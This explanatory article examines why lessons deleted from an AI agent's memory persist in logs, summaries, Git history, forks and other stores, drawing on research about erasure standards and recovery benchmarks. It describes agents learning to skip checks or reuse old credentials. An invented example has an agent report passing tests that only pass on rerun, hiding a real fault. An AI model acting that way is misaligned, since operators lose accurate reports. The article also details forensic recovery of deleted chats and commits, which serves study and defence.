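# Deleted agent memories and the copies that survive in logs, repositories and other agents' stores

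## What does it mean to delete a lesson from an agent's memory?

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that let it read files, run commands and carry out tasks with many steps. Agents that work on one project for weeks or months usually have a *memory store*, a set of files or database entries that the agent writes in one session and reads in the next, and that its operator can review and edit. Some entries are *lessons*, pieces of text such as facts, preferences, rules or methods that change how the agent acts later. An operator who finds a lesson wrong or unwelcome can delete the entry, hoping that the agent will stop acting on it. But the agent also leaves copies of what it has learned in logs, summaries, code and other people's notes, and deleting the entry does not remove those copies.

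### How an agent carries knowledge between sessions

An agent draws on its weights, its context window and its memory store. The *weights* are numbers set during training. They hold the model's general knowledge, and ordinary use does not change them. The *context window* is the text the model can take in at one time: instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the output of its tools. A new session starts with an empty window, so the agent loses whatever it worked out earlier, except what it loads from the memory store. A stored lesson therefore affects the agent only when it is in the window. Deleting that lesson looks easier than removing something from the weights, because the model cannot read text that is gone.

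*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, contrasts agents that reset after every task with agents that persist. A designer can check most of what matters in a resetting agent by looking at its current prompt and tool permissions. In a persistent agent, a preference from months ago can silently set the arguments of a tool call, and an old summary can outweigh fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher.

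Some memory stores are just text files. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes two kinds. People write standing instructions in one, and the agent uses the other for its own notes on corrections it has received, working preferences and decisions about the project. At the start of each session, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's index of notes, whichever comes first, and the agent opens the detailed files when it needs them. An operator can change or delete any of this in a text editor.

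Other systems keep memories in a database and have a language model write the entries. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how mem0, a memory layer for agents, does this. When new messages arrive, the system searches for related memories, and a language model reads both and writes new entries, which can be extracted facts, updates of older facts or session summaries. Those entries appear in later prompts, and the model writes further entries from them. In one run over long conversations, the model produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns. Deleting the original message leaves all of its descendants in place, so some researchers want deletion to cover the *lineage closure*, which is a source record together with everything derived from it.

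### Why operators edit the store

The most obvious reason to delete a lesson is that it is wrong. *Hippo* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from their own past runs, reports a small case from tasks on GitLab, a code-hosting site. One task asked which repositories with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to, and the correct answer was "N/A". The component that wrote lessons had access to that answer, and it stored the advice to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent then retrieved this advice on three related tasks whose answers were real repositories. It returned "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each task. After a redesign that hid the answer from the component and filtered out lucky successes, the stored lesson was a procedure for sorting and checking the list, and the agent succeeded in all eight attempts at the same tasks.

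Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this kind of effect on a larger scale. They ran three agents, mostly on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted a car's path, and one classified attacks on a network. Each agent stored past tasks with its own solutions, and for every new task the software fetched the most similar old ones as worked examples. The more closely the old task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. They call this the experience-following property. It helps when the old solution was right, but when it was wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the error. If the software saves the result, memory then contains another bad example that the software may fetch for a later task.

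They then varied what the agents kept. The table gives task success in percent. "Deletion" here means dropping a record once enough tasks have used it and the average score on those tasks is below a threshold.

| What the agent keeps | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Those plus every new run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
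| Those plus runs that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, with deletion | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Those plus runs that pass a check against the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with deletion | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Deleting poor records helped all three agents when a reliable judge decided which records were poor. When the judge was a language model, deletion hurt two of the three, the network agent badly. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the judge's limited knowledge of the task and its sometimes removing good examples. The abstract of their conference version, published in July 2026, adds that some runs that look correct still mislead an agent that reuses them. These results support curating memory, provided the curator can tell good records from bad. However, the scores measure how well the agents did their tasks afterwards, not whether a deleted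 record could still be read somewhere, which may be what matters when records are deleted for other reasons.

Private data is the clearest of those reasons. A user may mention a diagnosis or paste a password, and European data-protection law recognises a right to erasure. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent memory*, an overview of memory designs, lists secrets and private keys among the things that hardly belong in durable memory, along with speculative conclusions, passing errors and untrusted content. Untrusted content is awkward because the operator may never have seen it arrive. For example, an attacker plants an instruction in a web page, the agent reads the page and saves a note, and a detector flags the attack only after the note is saved.

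Some lessons record methods that get the agent the result it was after but that the operator does not want it to use. An agent may have found that it can skip a slow check, or that an old credential still works. Such a lesson can pass any test of usefulness, so the scoring rule in the table would probably keep it.

### An invented example

Suppose a coding agent has worked for some months on the software of an online shop. The example is invented, but nothing in it is exotic. In March some payment tests failed, the agent ran them again, and on the third run they passed. The agent's notes file now contains the line "the payment tests fail at random; rerun them until they pass". In May the operator discovers that the failures come from a real fault, which can charge a customer twice, and deletes the line. By then the lesson may also sit in these places:

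- The transcript, the saved log of the March session, holds the failing runs, the passing run and the message in which the agent drew its conclusion.
- A weekly summary, which the agent wrote from its transcripts, mentions that the payment tests are unreliable and pass on a retry.
- The repository's history keeps the earlier version of the notes file, because the team commits that file together with the code.
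- A retry script in the code runs the payment tests up to five times and stops at the first pass.
- The search index over the project's documents still has the old line, along with its *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text so that a search can find others of similar meaning.
- The team's notes include a page on testing, into which a colleague pasted the advice.
- A second agent's memory has its own wording of the rule, which that agent saved after reading the team's page.

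Claude Code alone has several of these places. According to Anthropic, session transcripts have their own retention period, teams share project instructions through version control, and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) can have separate memories. Unlike the rest of the list, the retry script contains the method but not the sentence, so an operator who searches every disk for "fail at random" will not find it.

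### Three standards of deletion

People can mean different things when they say a lesson "has been deleted", and much confusion comes from reporting a stronger claim than was proved.

The weakest claim is *entry removal*, which means that the memory store no longer contains the entry. A delete button usually does this, but some systems only lower an old entry's rank, so the right query can still find it. Ding and colleagues count 66 works on forgetting in their survey, compared with 269 on retrieval, and conclude that forgetting typically edits one representation of a record while the copies derived from it survive.

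*Full erasure* asks for more. Nobody can recover the lesson from any storage, either by reading a copy or by working it out from pieces. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) comes close to this with its rule that a deletion is correct only if the message is gone along with every message that the model derived from it. Even that can fall short, because records with an independent origin may together imply the deleted content. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, give an exact condition for a deleted fact. Let D be the set of conversation turns that state the fact, and let a *sufficient set* S be a minimal combination of other turns that implies it. A deletion X forgets the fact when

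D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set S.

The deletion must remove every direct statement of the fact and at least one item from every combination that would reveal it. Zhang and colleagues wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, with about sixteen sets of evidence that were each enough to reveal a given secret. They then deleted the turns that stated a secret and everything derived from those turns. When the model had to rely on the memory system's own search, correct answers in one of the five memory designs fell from 91–95% to 57–60%. When the model received the surviving evidence directly, it still answered 85–99% of the questions across the designs. An agent's failure to answer a question therefore doesn't show that the answer is gone. The deletion condition covers one memory store, and full erasure means applying the same test to the logs, the repository and everything else.

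The remaining standard, *behavioural forgetting*, concerns what the agent does: it behaves as if it had never seen the lesson. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, state it through an imaginary twin. Write R<sub>T</sub> for the agent's whole working state after T steps, z for the thing to forget, and R<sub>T</sub><sup>−z</sup> for the state that the same agent would have reached if z had never appeared. A forgetting operation U is exact when

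U(R<sub>T</sub>, z) = R<sub>T</sub><sup>−z</sup>.

Where the model picks its words with some randomness, the requirement is looser, and the two agents' future behaviour must follow nearly the same probabilities. Yao and colleagues tested common ways of forgetting against this standard during running sessions. Deleting the memory record resulted in exactly as much leakage as doing nothing. Redacting the source text stopped the agent from printing the forbidden string, but in 80% of episodes the agent still acted on a preference that the user had revoked, because the model's own summary had put the preference into other words.

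In the payment test example, the operator opens the notes file in May, sees no trace of the line, and correctly concludes that entry removal has succeeded. Full erasure has failed, because anyone with access to the repository can print last month's version of the file. Behavioural forgetting also fails, even if the agent never rereads the old line. In a new session, the notes load without the rule, but the agent runs the project's usual test command, which calls the retry script. The tests fail twice and pass on the third run, and the agent reports success. An otherwise identical agent that had never learned the lesson would not have written the script, and would now see a failed payment test. The agent might also find the weekly summary and copy the rule back into its notes, in which case entry removal would have failed too. How often agents look for such material unprompted is an empirical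 question.

Full erasure and behavioural forgetting can also occur separately. If a transcript survives on a disk that the agent can never read, erasure is incomplete, but the agent's behaviour may be unaffected. Conversely, an operator could delete every copy of the rule and still have an agent that works on software shaped by two months of ignored failures, which the twin would not have. Yao and colleagues' proof of exact forgetting excludes this second case by assuming that the agent has committed no outside side effects since the lesson arrived, which is a strong assumption for an agent that writes code every day.

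### Reconstruction and relearning

An agent can regain a deleted lesson in two ways. In *reconstruction*, it recovers the lesson from surviving copies or fragments, which is a failure of deletion. In *relearning*, it draws the same conclusion from new experience, which can happen even if the deletion was complete. The two may look identical from outside. For example, an agent that once learned to rerun payment tests until they pass could start doing so again in either case.

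A control group can separate them. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, built pairs of agents with the same model, background records and workflow. One agent of each pair received a secret code, which the software then deleted at its source while an earlier summary survived; the other never received the code. The measure is the difference between the rates at which the two recover it:

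ΔRec = Rec<sub>forget</sub> − Rec<sub>clean</sub>.

When asked one direct question, a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) gave the deleted code in 68% of cases on one test set and 64% on another. Agents that had never seen the code gave it in 0 out of 200 cases on both sets, so the recovered codes came from the original exposure.

An arbitrary code suits this design because nobody can guess or rediscover it. Lessons about work suit it less well. Many agents that had never seen the note would probably retry a failing test anyway, either from general knowledge in their weights or because the tests they are running do pass on a retry. The control rate would then be well above zero, and only the excess over it would count against the deletion. Behavioural forgetting already allows for this, because it requires the agent to act like its twin, which can also learn the lesson independently.

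The payment example is close to the boundary between reconstructing a lesson and relearning it. If the agent opens the March transcript and infers the rule from the old test output, it is reconstructing the rule from the source record, even if it never reaches the message that states it. If it runs the tests itself in June and sees the same pattern, it has relearned the rule, and no deletion could have prevented that. The operator would have to repair the fault or write a new instruction to report failing payment tests.

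## What do conversation logs and summaries keep, and can a lesson be rebuilt from them?

The fullest copy of a lesson outside the memory store is usually the log of the session in which the agent learned it. The log contains the evidence for the lesson as well as the agent's conclusion. Summaries contain less, but they matter more in daily use because many systems load them into the agent's context automatically.

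### What a transcript holds and how long it lasts

Claude Code writes a transcript of each session to the user's disk. According to Anthropic, the transcript includes everything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text, so if a command prints a password, the transcript will contain it. The transcript can also hold the instruction files that the software loaded. It is stored in plain text, and only the operating system's file permissions protect it.

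One line in a notes file can therefore end up in many transcripts. In the online shop example, the agent wrote its rule in March about rerunning payment tests, and each later session in which it opened the notes with a tool made another copy. Deleting the line can add one more if the operator asks the agent to do it instead of using a text editor. The agent makes that edit with a tool too, so the new transcript will probably contain the deleted text.

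By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days. Users can shorten the period to one day, or lengthen it. Willison (2025), a programmer with 379 megabytes of these logs, called the automatic deletion "nasty" and recommended a setting that delays it for 274 years. An operator could easily miss the exceptions. Recent versions keep transcripts indefinitely if the session was started or last continued in Claude Desktop or Cowork, two other Anthropic products, unless the user or the organisation sets a limit. The clean-up also pauses when the software can't safely determine the retention period, for example because it can't read a settings file. These rules apply to transcripts on the user's disk. Anthropic has a separate standard retention period for commercial customers' data, which is also 30 days.

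With the default settings, the March transcript would be gone by the time the operator deletes the line in May, but a transcript from late April in which the agent read its notes might still exist. The clean-up doesn't delete the agent's own notes, however old they are. After about a month, a project will often have lost the original record of a lesson but kept what the agent derived from it.

An operator who doesn't want to wait for the 30-day clean-up can run a purge command. It deletes a project's transcripts, saved file versions, matching lines of the prompt history and the agent's notes, so it removes much more than a single lesson. The purge leaves the temporary folder where the agent keeps drafts and helper scripts. Neither the purge nor the 30-day clean-up deletes *heap snapshots*, which are diagnostic files that copy the program's working memory to disk and contain the full conversation.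 A setting can also stop Claude Code from writing transcripts at all, but then users can't resume old sessions from them and the operator has less to consult when something goes wrong.

### Deleted chats in a running program

A conversation can remain in a program's working memory even when no file contains it. In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues from the Georgia Institute of Technology recovered deleted chats from Android apps that run a language model on the phone itself. They began with Iris, an app that saves no chat logs to disk and discards the current session when the user presses "new chat". They found that Iris only dropped its reference to the conversation, so the data stayed in memory until something overwrote it.

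Some of this data is the conversation itself, stored as *tokens*, numbers that each represent a piece of text. Anyone who has the model file can turn the tokens back into words. The rest is the *KV cache*, intermediate results that the model stores for each token to avoid recomputing them. The team's tool finds the model file on the phone, decodes the tokens, locates the cache and loads everything into a new session of the same model. An investigator can then ask the model what the user said in the original session.

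Xu and colleagues tested ten apps, each with three small models and two context window sizes. In every session, they fed the model invented project notes until the conversation overflowed the window, then deleted the chat in the app. The tool recovered all the tokens still inside the window and, on average, over 30% of those that had dropped out. In one session, the window still held 14 of the 100 notes, and the reloaded session listed 26.

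The method only works while the app is still running, and the researchers had full administrative access to the phone. Agents don't normally read the raw memory of the program that runs them, so the method is more useful to investigators and attackers than to agents. It shows that text can stay in that memory after leaving the context window, though this has little bearing on how an agent behaves.

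### What compaction leaves behind

When a conversation gets too long for the context window, many agent systems use *compaction*, which replaces the conversation with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. The model then reads the summary, but the system can still store the original messages. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* describes a memory system called MemGPT, which keeps past messages in an external database where the model can fetch them and maintains a running summary of earlier conversations.

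A running summary can keep a lesson long after its source is gone. Suppose the first summary of the March session says that payment tests are unreliable and pass on a retry. The model sees that summary when it writes the next one, and may repeat the remark. After a few rounds, the window contains none of the original messages but still includes the remark, perhaps reworded so that a search for the original sentence wouldn't find it. Yao and colleagues' redaction test failed in much the same way, when the agent acted on its own paraphrase of a preference that they had removed from the source text.

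Compaction also loses information, so any round may drop a lesson. An operator can't count on this and would have to read the current summary to check. If the lesson is still there, it may be hard to remove, because the same paragraph can draw on dozens of messages that the operator wants to keep.

### Facts that came back in three chat products

Olga Ohrimenko, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, tried to delete facts from three commercial products in August 2026 for *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*. The products have different controls, so she deleted something different in each.

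A ChatGPT user shared a fact and then asked the model to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Such a request doesn't remove the original message from the conversation.

Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps a list of "Saved memories" separate from its chats. When a user asked Copilot to remove a sensitive fact, the fact disappeared from the list and Copilot replied that it would not retain it. Copilot still referred to the fact later in the conversation, because the chat history contained it.

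Gemini gives users finer control by letting them delete individual prompts. After the user deleted every message that named the city they lived in, Gemini inferred the city from the remaining replies and included it in a job application.

These are single demonstrations and give no failure rates. Ohrimenko also ran a larger test of asking the model to forget, using two small OpenAI models. The models could see the whole conversation and were told to remove whatever the user asked them to remove. Before any request, both correctly answered every question about 100 invented people. After the user asked them to remove the relevant facts, they still correctly answered 96% and 98.5% of the questions about those facts. Without the conversation, they answered less than 2% correctly. On a second set of facts, about invented authors, one model's score rose from 89% to 95% after the deletion requests.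 Ohrimenko suggests the score may have risen because each request repeated the fact and so moved it closer to the question.

Ohrimenko reported the behaviour to the companies, which acknowledged her reports. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page that the company has updated since her tests, still lists separate controls for separate copies:

| What the user does | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
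| Deletes a saved memory | The entry | Mentions of it in past chats |
| Deletes a chat | The conversation | A saved memory made from it |
| Chooses "Don't mention this again" | Nothing, but ChatGPT should refer to it less | The original source |
| Turns off the use of chat history | What ChatGPT remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |

OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact properly to delete the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared it, and then to clear the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), uploaded files and connected apps. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. According to another OpenAI help page, deleting a chat also removes any connected-app data inside it, but archiving the chat removes neither the chat nor the data. As in August, a user who wants to remove one fact from a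 long conversation must either delete the whole chat or leave the fact in it. The Copilot and Gemini results describe those products as they were that month.

### How later replies give away a deleted message

In the short Gemini conversation, the user asked Gemini to keep its answers brief and to use only what they shared in the chat. They said they lived in Paris and asked whether there was a river nearby. Gemini answered that the Seine runs through Paris. The user asked if they could swim there, and Gemini said that swimming in the Seine was generally prohibited and unsafe. When the user asked about museums, Gemini named the Louvre, the Musée d'Orsay and the Musée de l'Orangerie.

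The user then deleted the statement about living in Paris, Gemini's acknowledgement, and the question and answer about the river. None of the remaining replies gave Paris as the user's home, but the text still mentioned the Seine and three Paris museums. When the user asked for a job application paragraph that included a preferred city, Gemini named Paris.

The reply about swimming and the list of museums were each a sufficient set under Zhang and colleagues' condition for forgetting. Either could reveal the city, so the user would have had to delete both. Neither looks like personal information, and a user who searched the chat for their own statements would find nothing to delete.

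It might seem that a short context window would solve the problem, because the model soon stops seeing the original message. Ohrimenko shows why it doesn't with a second version of the Paris conversation, in which a small model sees only the last five messages:

1. Message 1 states where the user lives.
2. The model writes message 4, a reply that reflects the user's location, with message 1 still in view.
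3. The user sends message 7. The window now runs from message 3 to message 7, so message 1 is out but message 4 is in.
4. The model writes message 8, and the location is in that reply too.

Message 8 can then pass the location on in the same way. As long as a reply repeats the information every few messages, it can travel through a conversation of any length. A reply therefore matters if the deleted message influenced it, even indirectly, and Ohrimenko's formal definition of deletion follows these chains of influence.

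One weakness of the Gemini result is that outsiders can't see everything a commercial product puts into its prompt. Gemini is unlikely to have got the city from the user's connection, because the conversation took place outside France. It seems most likely that Gemini inferred Paris from the Seine and the Louvre, but it may have had another copy of the deleted message. To find out which, researchers need to control the whole memory.

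### Recovery from a surviving summary

Saleh and colleagues' AfterDeleteBench provides that control by pairing each agent exposed to a secret code with one that receives a neutral message instead. It has two test sets of 200 pairs each. For one set, the researchers drew new names and values from the lists they had used in development, and for the other they used unfamiliar wording and vocabulary. After the deletion, a separate program with access to the agent's replies but not its memory queries the agent for the code. A recovery counts only if the submitted answer matches the code exactly.

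The experiment compared two memory designs. *Flat* memory contains only the individual messages, and no agent recovered a code from it after the deletion. *Hierarchical* memory also contains a summary that the software made before the deletion. Qwen, the small model that gave the deleted code in 68% and 64% of cases, had hierarchical memory. The code very probably came from the summary, since that is the main difference between the designs.

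The average of about two thirds combines very different results. Each test set contains four kinds of profile. In three of them, at least one message states the code outright, and the agent recovered 136 of 150 codes on one set and 128 of 150 on the other. In the fourth kind, separate messages contain parts of the code, and the agent recovered none of the 50 codes on either set. None of the eight ways of questioning the team tried changed this. The method of questioning made little difference elsewhere too. Across all the runs, 3,081 of the 3,088 recoveries came on the first question, and two questioners trained by reinforcement learning did no better than a fixed script.

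Some features of the set-up make recovery easy. The "summary" is the text of the messages joined together, so it copies the code exactly, where a real summary would shorten or reword it. The software also puts all the surviving memory into the model's prompt, so the model doesn't have to search for anything. When the researchers passed on only the half of the entries that best matched the question, recovery hardly fell, to 66.5% and 59.5%. Even then, the model didn't have to decide for itself whether to open a month-old log. AfterDeleteBench also has no group of agents that kept the original message, so we can't tell from the results how much the deletion reduced recovery, or whether it did at all.

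### Rebuilding a secret from its parts

Saleh and colleagues tested more directly whether a secret is safe once no complete copy remains, as the zero for scattered codes might suggest. Their codes were made of a region, a memorable word and a number. In the main condition, the memory held the three labelled parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. The complete code was nowhere in the text the model received. They ran 104 pairs for each model and test set. The first two columns of figures give the difference in exact recovery between the exposed agents and their twins, in percentage points. The last column gives the percentage of exposed agents that still revealed the region after the number was gone.

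| Model and test set | Complete code survives | Only the parts survive | Number missing: region revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, familiar wording | 53.8 | 81.7 | 89.4 |
| Qwen, unfamiliar wording | 58.7 | 61.5 | 66.3 |
| Mistral, familiar wording | 100 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Mistral, unfamiliar wording | 72.1 | 85.6 | 97.1 |
| Phi-3, familiar wording | 96.2 | 92.3 | 98.1 |
| Phi-3, unfamiliar wording | 97.1 | 92.3 | 89.4 |

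The models rebuilt the exact code from its parts in 62% to 99% of cases. Qwen did better with the parts than with the complete code in memory. When the number was missing, no model recovered the full code, but all of them still revealed the other parts. A test that counts only complete secrets would record this as a perfect deletion.

The labelled parts in this test gave very different results from the scattered codes in the earlier one, probably because this time the model had every part and a rule for joining them. That made the task closer to filling in a form than to drawing an inference. For lessons about work, the model's general knowledge may often supply the rule. For example, a transcript in which the payment tests fail twice and pass on the third run contains all the parts of "rerun them until they pass", and a capable coding model hardly needs instructions to combine them.

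That is an extrapolation, because AfterDeleteBench uses invented codes rather than rules or methods. Its models are also small by 2026 standards. A stronger model could probably combine looser clues than these, as Gemini did with the museums, so the benchmark may understate the risk on this point. The verbatim summary tends to make it overstate the risk, and it is hard to say which effect is larger for a real agent.

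### Disclosures that the scorer missed

When Saleh and colleagues first ran Mistral and Phi-3 on the benchmark, both models scored zero, which looked like successful forgetting. The zeros may have come from a formatting error, because the prompt asked for the answer inside a nested field while the scoring program looked for it at the top level of the reply. The team hadn't kept the raw replies from those runs, so it couldn't check what the models had written.

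The researchers repeated the test on new profiles and this time kept the replies. With the mismatched format, Mistral and Phi-3 again had an official score of zero on the familiar test set, but the deleted code was in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's. When the prompt asked for the format that the scorer could read, measured recovery rose to 72% for Mistral and 75% for Phi-3. For Qwen, the same correction lowered measured recovery from 70% to 62%.

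The raw output of a deletion test needs to be checked again even when the score is zero. A search for the exact code would have caught these disclosures, but it wouldn't catch a paraphrase, so a lesson in ordinary language is harder to check for.

### Stopping the agent from saving the secret again

An agent that recovers a deleted secret may write it back into its memory. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter to prevent this. When the software deletes a secret, it computes a keyed fingerprint, a short value that lets it recognise the secret without storing it in readable form. It keeps the fingerprint where the agent can't reach it. Before saving each new entry, the software compares fingerprints and refuses an exact match.

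The filter blocked every attempt to save a recovered code but did not change the surviving summary. With or without the filter, Qwen recovered the code in 73.5% of cases on one test set and 74.5% on the other. In a fresh session that didn't include the earlier questioning, Qwen still gave the code in 68% and 63.5% of cases, respectively.

On the first test set, the rate in fresh sessions was only 51% with the filter off, lower than when the software stopped the agent from saving the code. The scoring problem probably explains this as well. In a follow-up with the same faulty format, Saleh and colleagues started both versions from identical states, using 76 cases in which the agent had already recovered the code. The official count of successful recalls was 72 without a save and 55 with one, but all 76 replies contained the code either way. With the corrected format, saving the code raised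 Qwen's later recall from 64 to all 76 of these cases, but made little difference for Mistral and Phi-3. A secret can therefore leak without being written back, though writing it back can make the leak more reliable.

The filter also blocks only exact matches. It let through all 20 harmless entries that resembled a deleted code, including some that differed by only one character. This avoids false alarms, but the filter would also let through the real code in lower case. In the payment example, it would stop the agent from saving the exact line "the payment tests fail at random; rerun them until they pass", but not "payment tests are flaky, just retry". To catch the second version, the software would have to compare meanings, which would require keeping some description of the deleted lesson. That description would itself be a surviving copy, and the operator would have to keep it away from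 the agent.

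## What does a code repository keep after a memory file is edited?

Transcripts usually expire, but a code repository keeps every version of a project's files for as long as the project lasts. In the online shop example, those files include the agent's notes.

### How Git stores a project's past

Most software teams use Git, a *version control* program that records the state of a folder on command. Each record is a *commit*, which Git's documentation compares to a picture of all the files at that moment. Many people think of a commit as a list of changes instead, and GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) attributes much of the confusion about Git to that idea.

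According to Git's *Branches in a Nutshell*, a commit also contains the author's name and email address, a message, and pointers to the commit or commits before it. Anyone who follows those pointers backwards can read the project's whole history. A *branch* is a named pointer to one commit, and Git moves it forward with each new commit. A commit's name is its *hash*, a string of digits and letters that Git computes from the commit's contents, including the hashes of the commits before it. Altering an old commit therefore changes its hash and the hash of every commit that follows.

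Each developer normally works in a *clone*, a copy of the repository with its full history, and *pushes* new commits to a shared server. *Pulling* fetches other people's commits from the server and merges them. Coding agents usually work in clones too.

### Removing the line in a new commit

In May, the operator deletes "the payment tests fail at random; rerun them until they pass" from the notes and commits the change. Git stores a new snapshot without the line and moves the branch to it. The snapshots from March to May still contain the line, and one command prints the notes as they stood in April. As *do we think of git commits as diffs snapshots or histories* (2024) explains, Git can open a commit from a million commits ago as easily as yesterday's.

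The new commit also makes the removed text easier to find. Tools that display the change show the deleted line with a minus sign in front. `git log -S` followed by a phrase lists the commits that added or removed that phrase, which here would be one from March and one from May. If the operator's commit message is "remove wrong advice about rerunning payment tests", it paraphrases the deleted lesson.

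After the edit, the agent no longer loads the rule with its notes, but the old snapshots that contain it are still in the agent's own clone, in every colleague's clone and on the server. Anyone with access to one of these can read the rule, including an agent that searches the history.

### Rewriting the history

To remove the line from the old snapshots, the operator has to replace them. The usual tool is *git-filter-repo*, which rewrites the history as new commits without the unwanted material. It can drop a file from every commit, but that would also remove the good lessons in the notes and the current version of the file. It is better to have the tool replace only that line wherever it occurs.

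The tool matches exact text or patterns, so it would miss a reworded copy of the lesson. It changes commit messages only if the operator uses a separate option. The manual recommends checking the result with `git log -S`, but that search also finds only the wording the operator thought to look for.

Every commit from March onwards now has a new hash. The operator *force-pushes* the new history, which makes the server's branches point to the rewritten commits. Anyone who browses those branches no longer finds the line, but the server may still store the old commits.

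The manual also tells users to run the tool in a fresh clone, since a mistake can destroy work. The operator has therefore cleaned only the new copy. The agent's everyday working folder and the colleagues' clones still have the old history.

### Clearing the agent's machine

Suppose the operator now moves the agent's clone to the new history. The old commits become *unreachable* (no branch or tag leads to them), but they stay on the disk. Git keeps a local record, the *reflog*, of where each branch has pointed, so that people can undo mistakes. Under Git's default settings, a reflog entry lasts 90 days, or 30 if its commit is no longer part of the branch. While the entry exists, anyone using that machine can get the commit back.

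After that, Git can delete the commit in a clean-up called *garbage collection*, which by default keeps unreachable data less than two weeks old. Git regularly checks whether a clean-up is due, but Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* says the check usually does nothing. A full clean-up starts only when enough loose objects have built up, by default about 6,700. In a repository with little activity, the March snapshot could remain readable long after its reflog entry has expired.

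The operator can avoid the wait with two commands, one that empties the reflog and one that deletes unreachable data immediately. The first also discards unfinished work saved with Git's "stash" feature. The operator has to delete any tags that point into the old history beforehand, because Git keeps everything reachable from a tag. According to an older edition of Git's manual, garbage collection also keeps data reachable from other places, including the clone's record of the server's branches.

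To check the result, the operator can look up the old hash of the first commit that the rewrite changed. An error means that the commit is gone. If Git still finds the commit, some pointer to it has survived, and the operator has to find that pointer. Deleting the clone and making a new one is simpler, provided that the old clone holds no unpushed work.

The agent's clone is now clean. The operator could do all of this alone, because it involved only machines under the operator's control.

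### Copies that other people control

The remaining copies have different owners:

| Copy | Who can remove it |
|---|---|
| Colleagues' clones | Each colleague |
| *Forks*, copies of the repository under other accounts on the hosting service | The owner of each fork |
| Pull-request pages and cached pages of old commits | The hosting service, or the administrator of a self-hosted server |
| Build logs | Whoever administers the build service |

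A *pull request* is a proposal to merge a set of commits, with a web page where colleagues can read and discuss the changes. GitHub doesn't let a force-push alter the pointers behind these pages. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that old commits may remain accessible on these pull request pages, in clones and forks, and at web addresses that contain their hashes.

GitHub's support staff can remove the pull-request references and cached pages, and then run garbage collection on the server. But they do this only for sensitive data, and only if changing a leaked password or key wouldn't solve the problem. Bad advice about payment tests is unlikely to qualify, so the operator probably can't complete the deletion on GitHub.

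A company that runs its own GitHub server has more control. GitHub's guide for self-hosted servers explains how an administrator can find every branch, tag, pull request and fork that still leads to the old commit. The server will not purge the commit while any of these references remains.

A service that runs the tests automatically after each push saves their output in a build log. This log is stored outside the Git history, so rewriting the repository doesn't change it. A log of the payment tests from March would contain the same evidence for the rule as the agent's transcript.

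Public repositories are harder still to clean. In *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, Leon showed in 2024 that commits from a deleted fork could still be opened through the original repository. Commits from a deleted repository also stayed available as long as one fork existed. In three popular repositories belonging to a large AI company, his team found 40 working access keys that users had committed to forks and then deleted. Opening a commit this way requires its hash, but GitHub accepts shortened hashes, and there are only 65,536 possible four-character combinations.

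Outsiders can also look up the hashes. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov used a public archive of GitHub activity to find force-pushes since 2020. He recovered commits that developers had tried to remove, and the affected companies paid $25,000 in rewards for the secrets in them. The shop's repository is presumably private, so this archive wouldn't cover it. An open-source project that commits its agent's notes would be exposed to both methods.

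One old clone can undo even a thorough clean-up. Suppose a colleague cloned the repository in April and pulls after the rewrite. Git merges the old history with the new one, and the colleague's next push sends the old commits back to the server. The merge may also restore the deleted line to the current notes file, because the line never existed in the rewritten history and Git can treat the April copy as a new addition. If the line had been deleted in an ordinary commit, without a rewrite, the same pull would have removed it from the colleague's copy.

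An agent that pulls and pushes from an old clone would cause the same trouble, even if it never looked for the lesson. Some servers can reject pushes that contain banned commits, but few have this feature built in, according to the *git-filter-repo* manual.

### Memory systems that commit every change

The shop's notes ended up in version control by chance, but some memory systems are designed to use Git. Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory, gives each agent a Git repository for its memory. According to the system's documentation, *MemFS*, every memory edit becomes a commit. A cloud agent's repository is on Letta's servers, and the agent works on a clone on whatever computer it is using.

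Letta's *Context Repositories* gives practical reasons for keeping agent memory in a repository. Subagents can each work on a separate copy of the memory and then merge their changes, and every change has a message describing it. If a bad note gets in, an operator can see when it was added and return to an earlier version.

A repository can roll back a memory file only because it keeps the earlier versions, so a lesson deleted in the ordinary way remains in the history. Descriptive commit messages may also contain a version of the lesson. An edit stays on one computer until someone commits and pushes it, so deleting a line locally doesn't change the agent's memory elsewhere. Letta's tool for tidying the memory starts by making a backup, which creates another copy.

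New memories can also come from outside the repository. Letta's set-up tool can fill an agent's memory from old Claude Code and Codex conversations, and a background process regularly saves important information from recent ones. If the operator deletes a lesson but keeps the conversation it came from, either one could save the lesson again.

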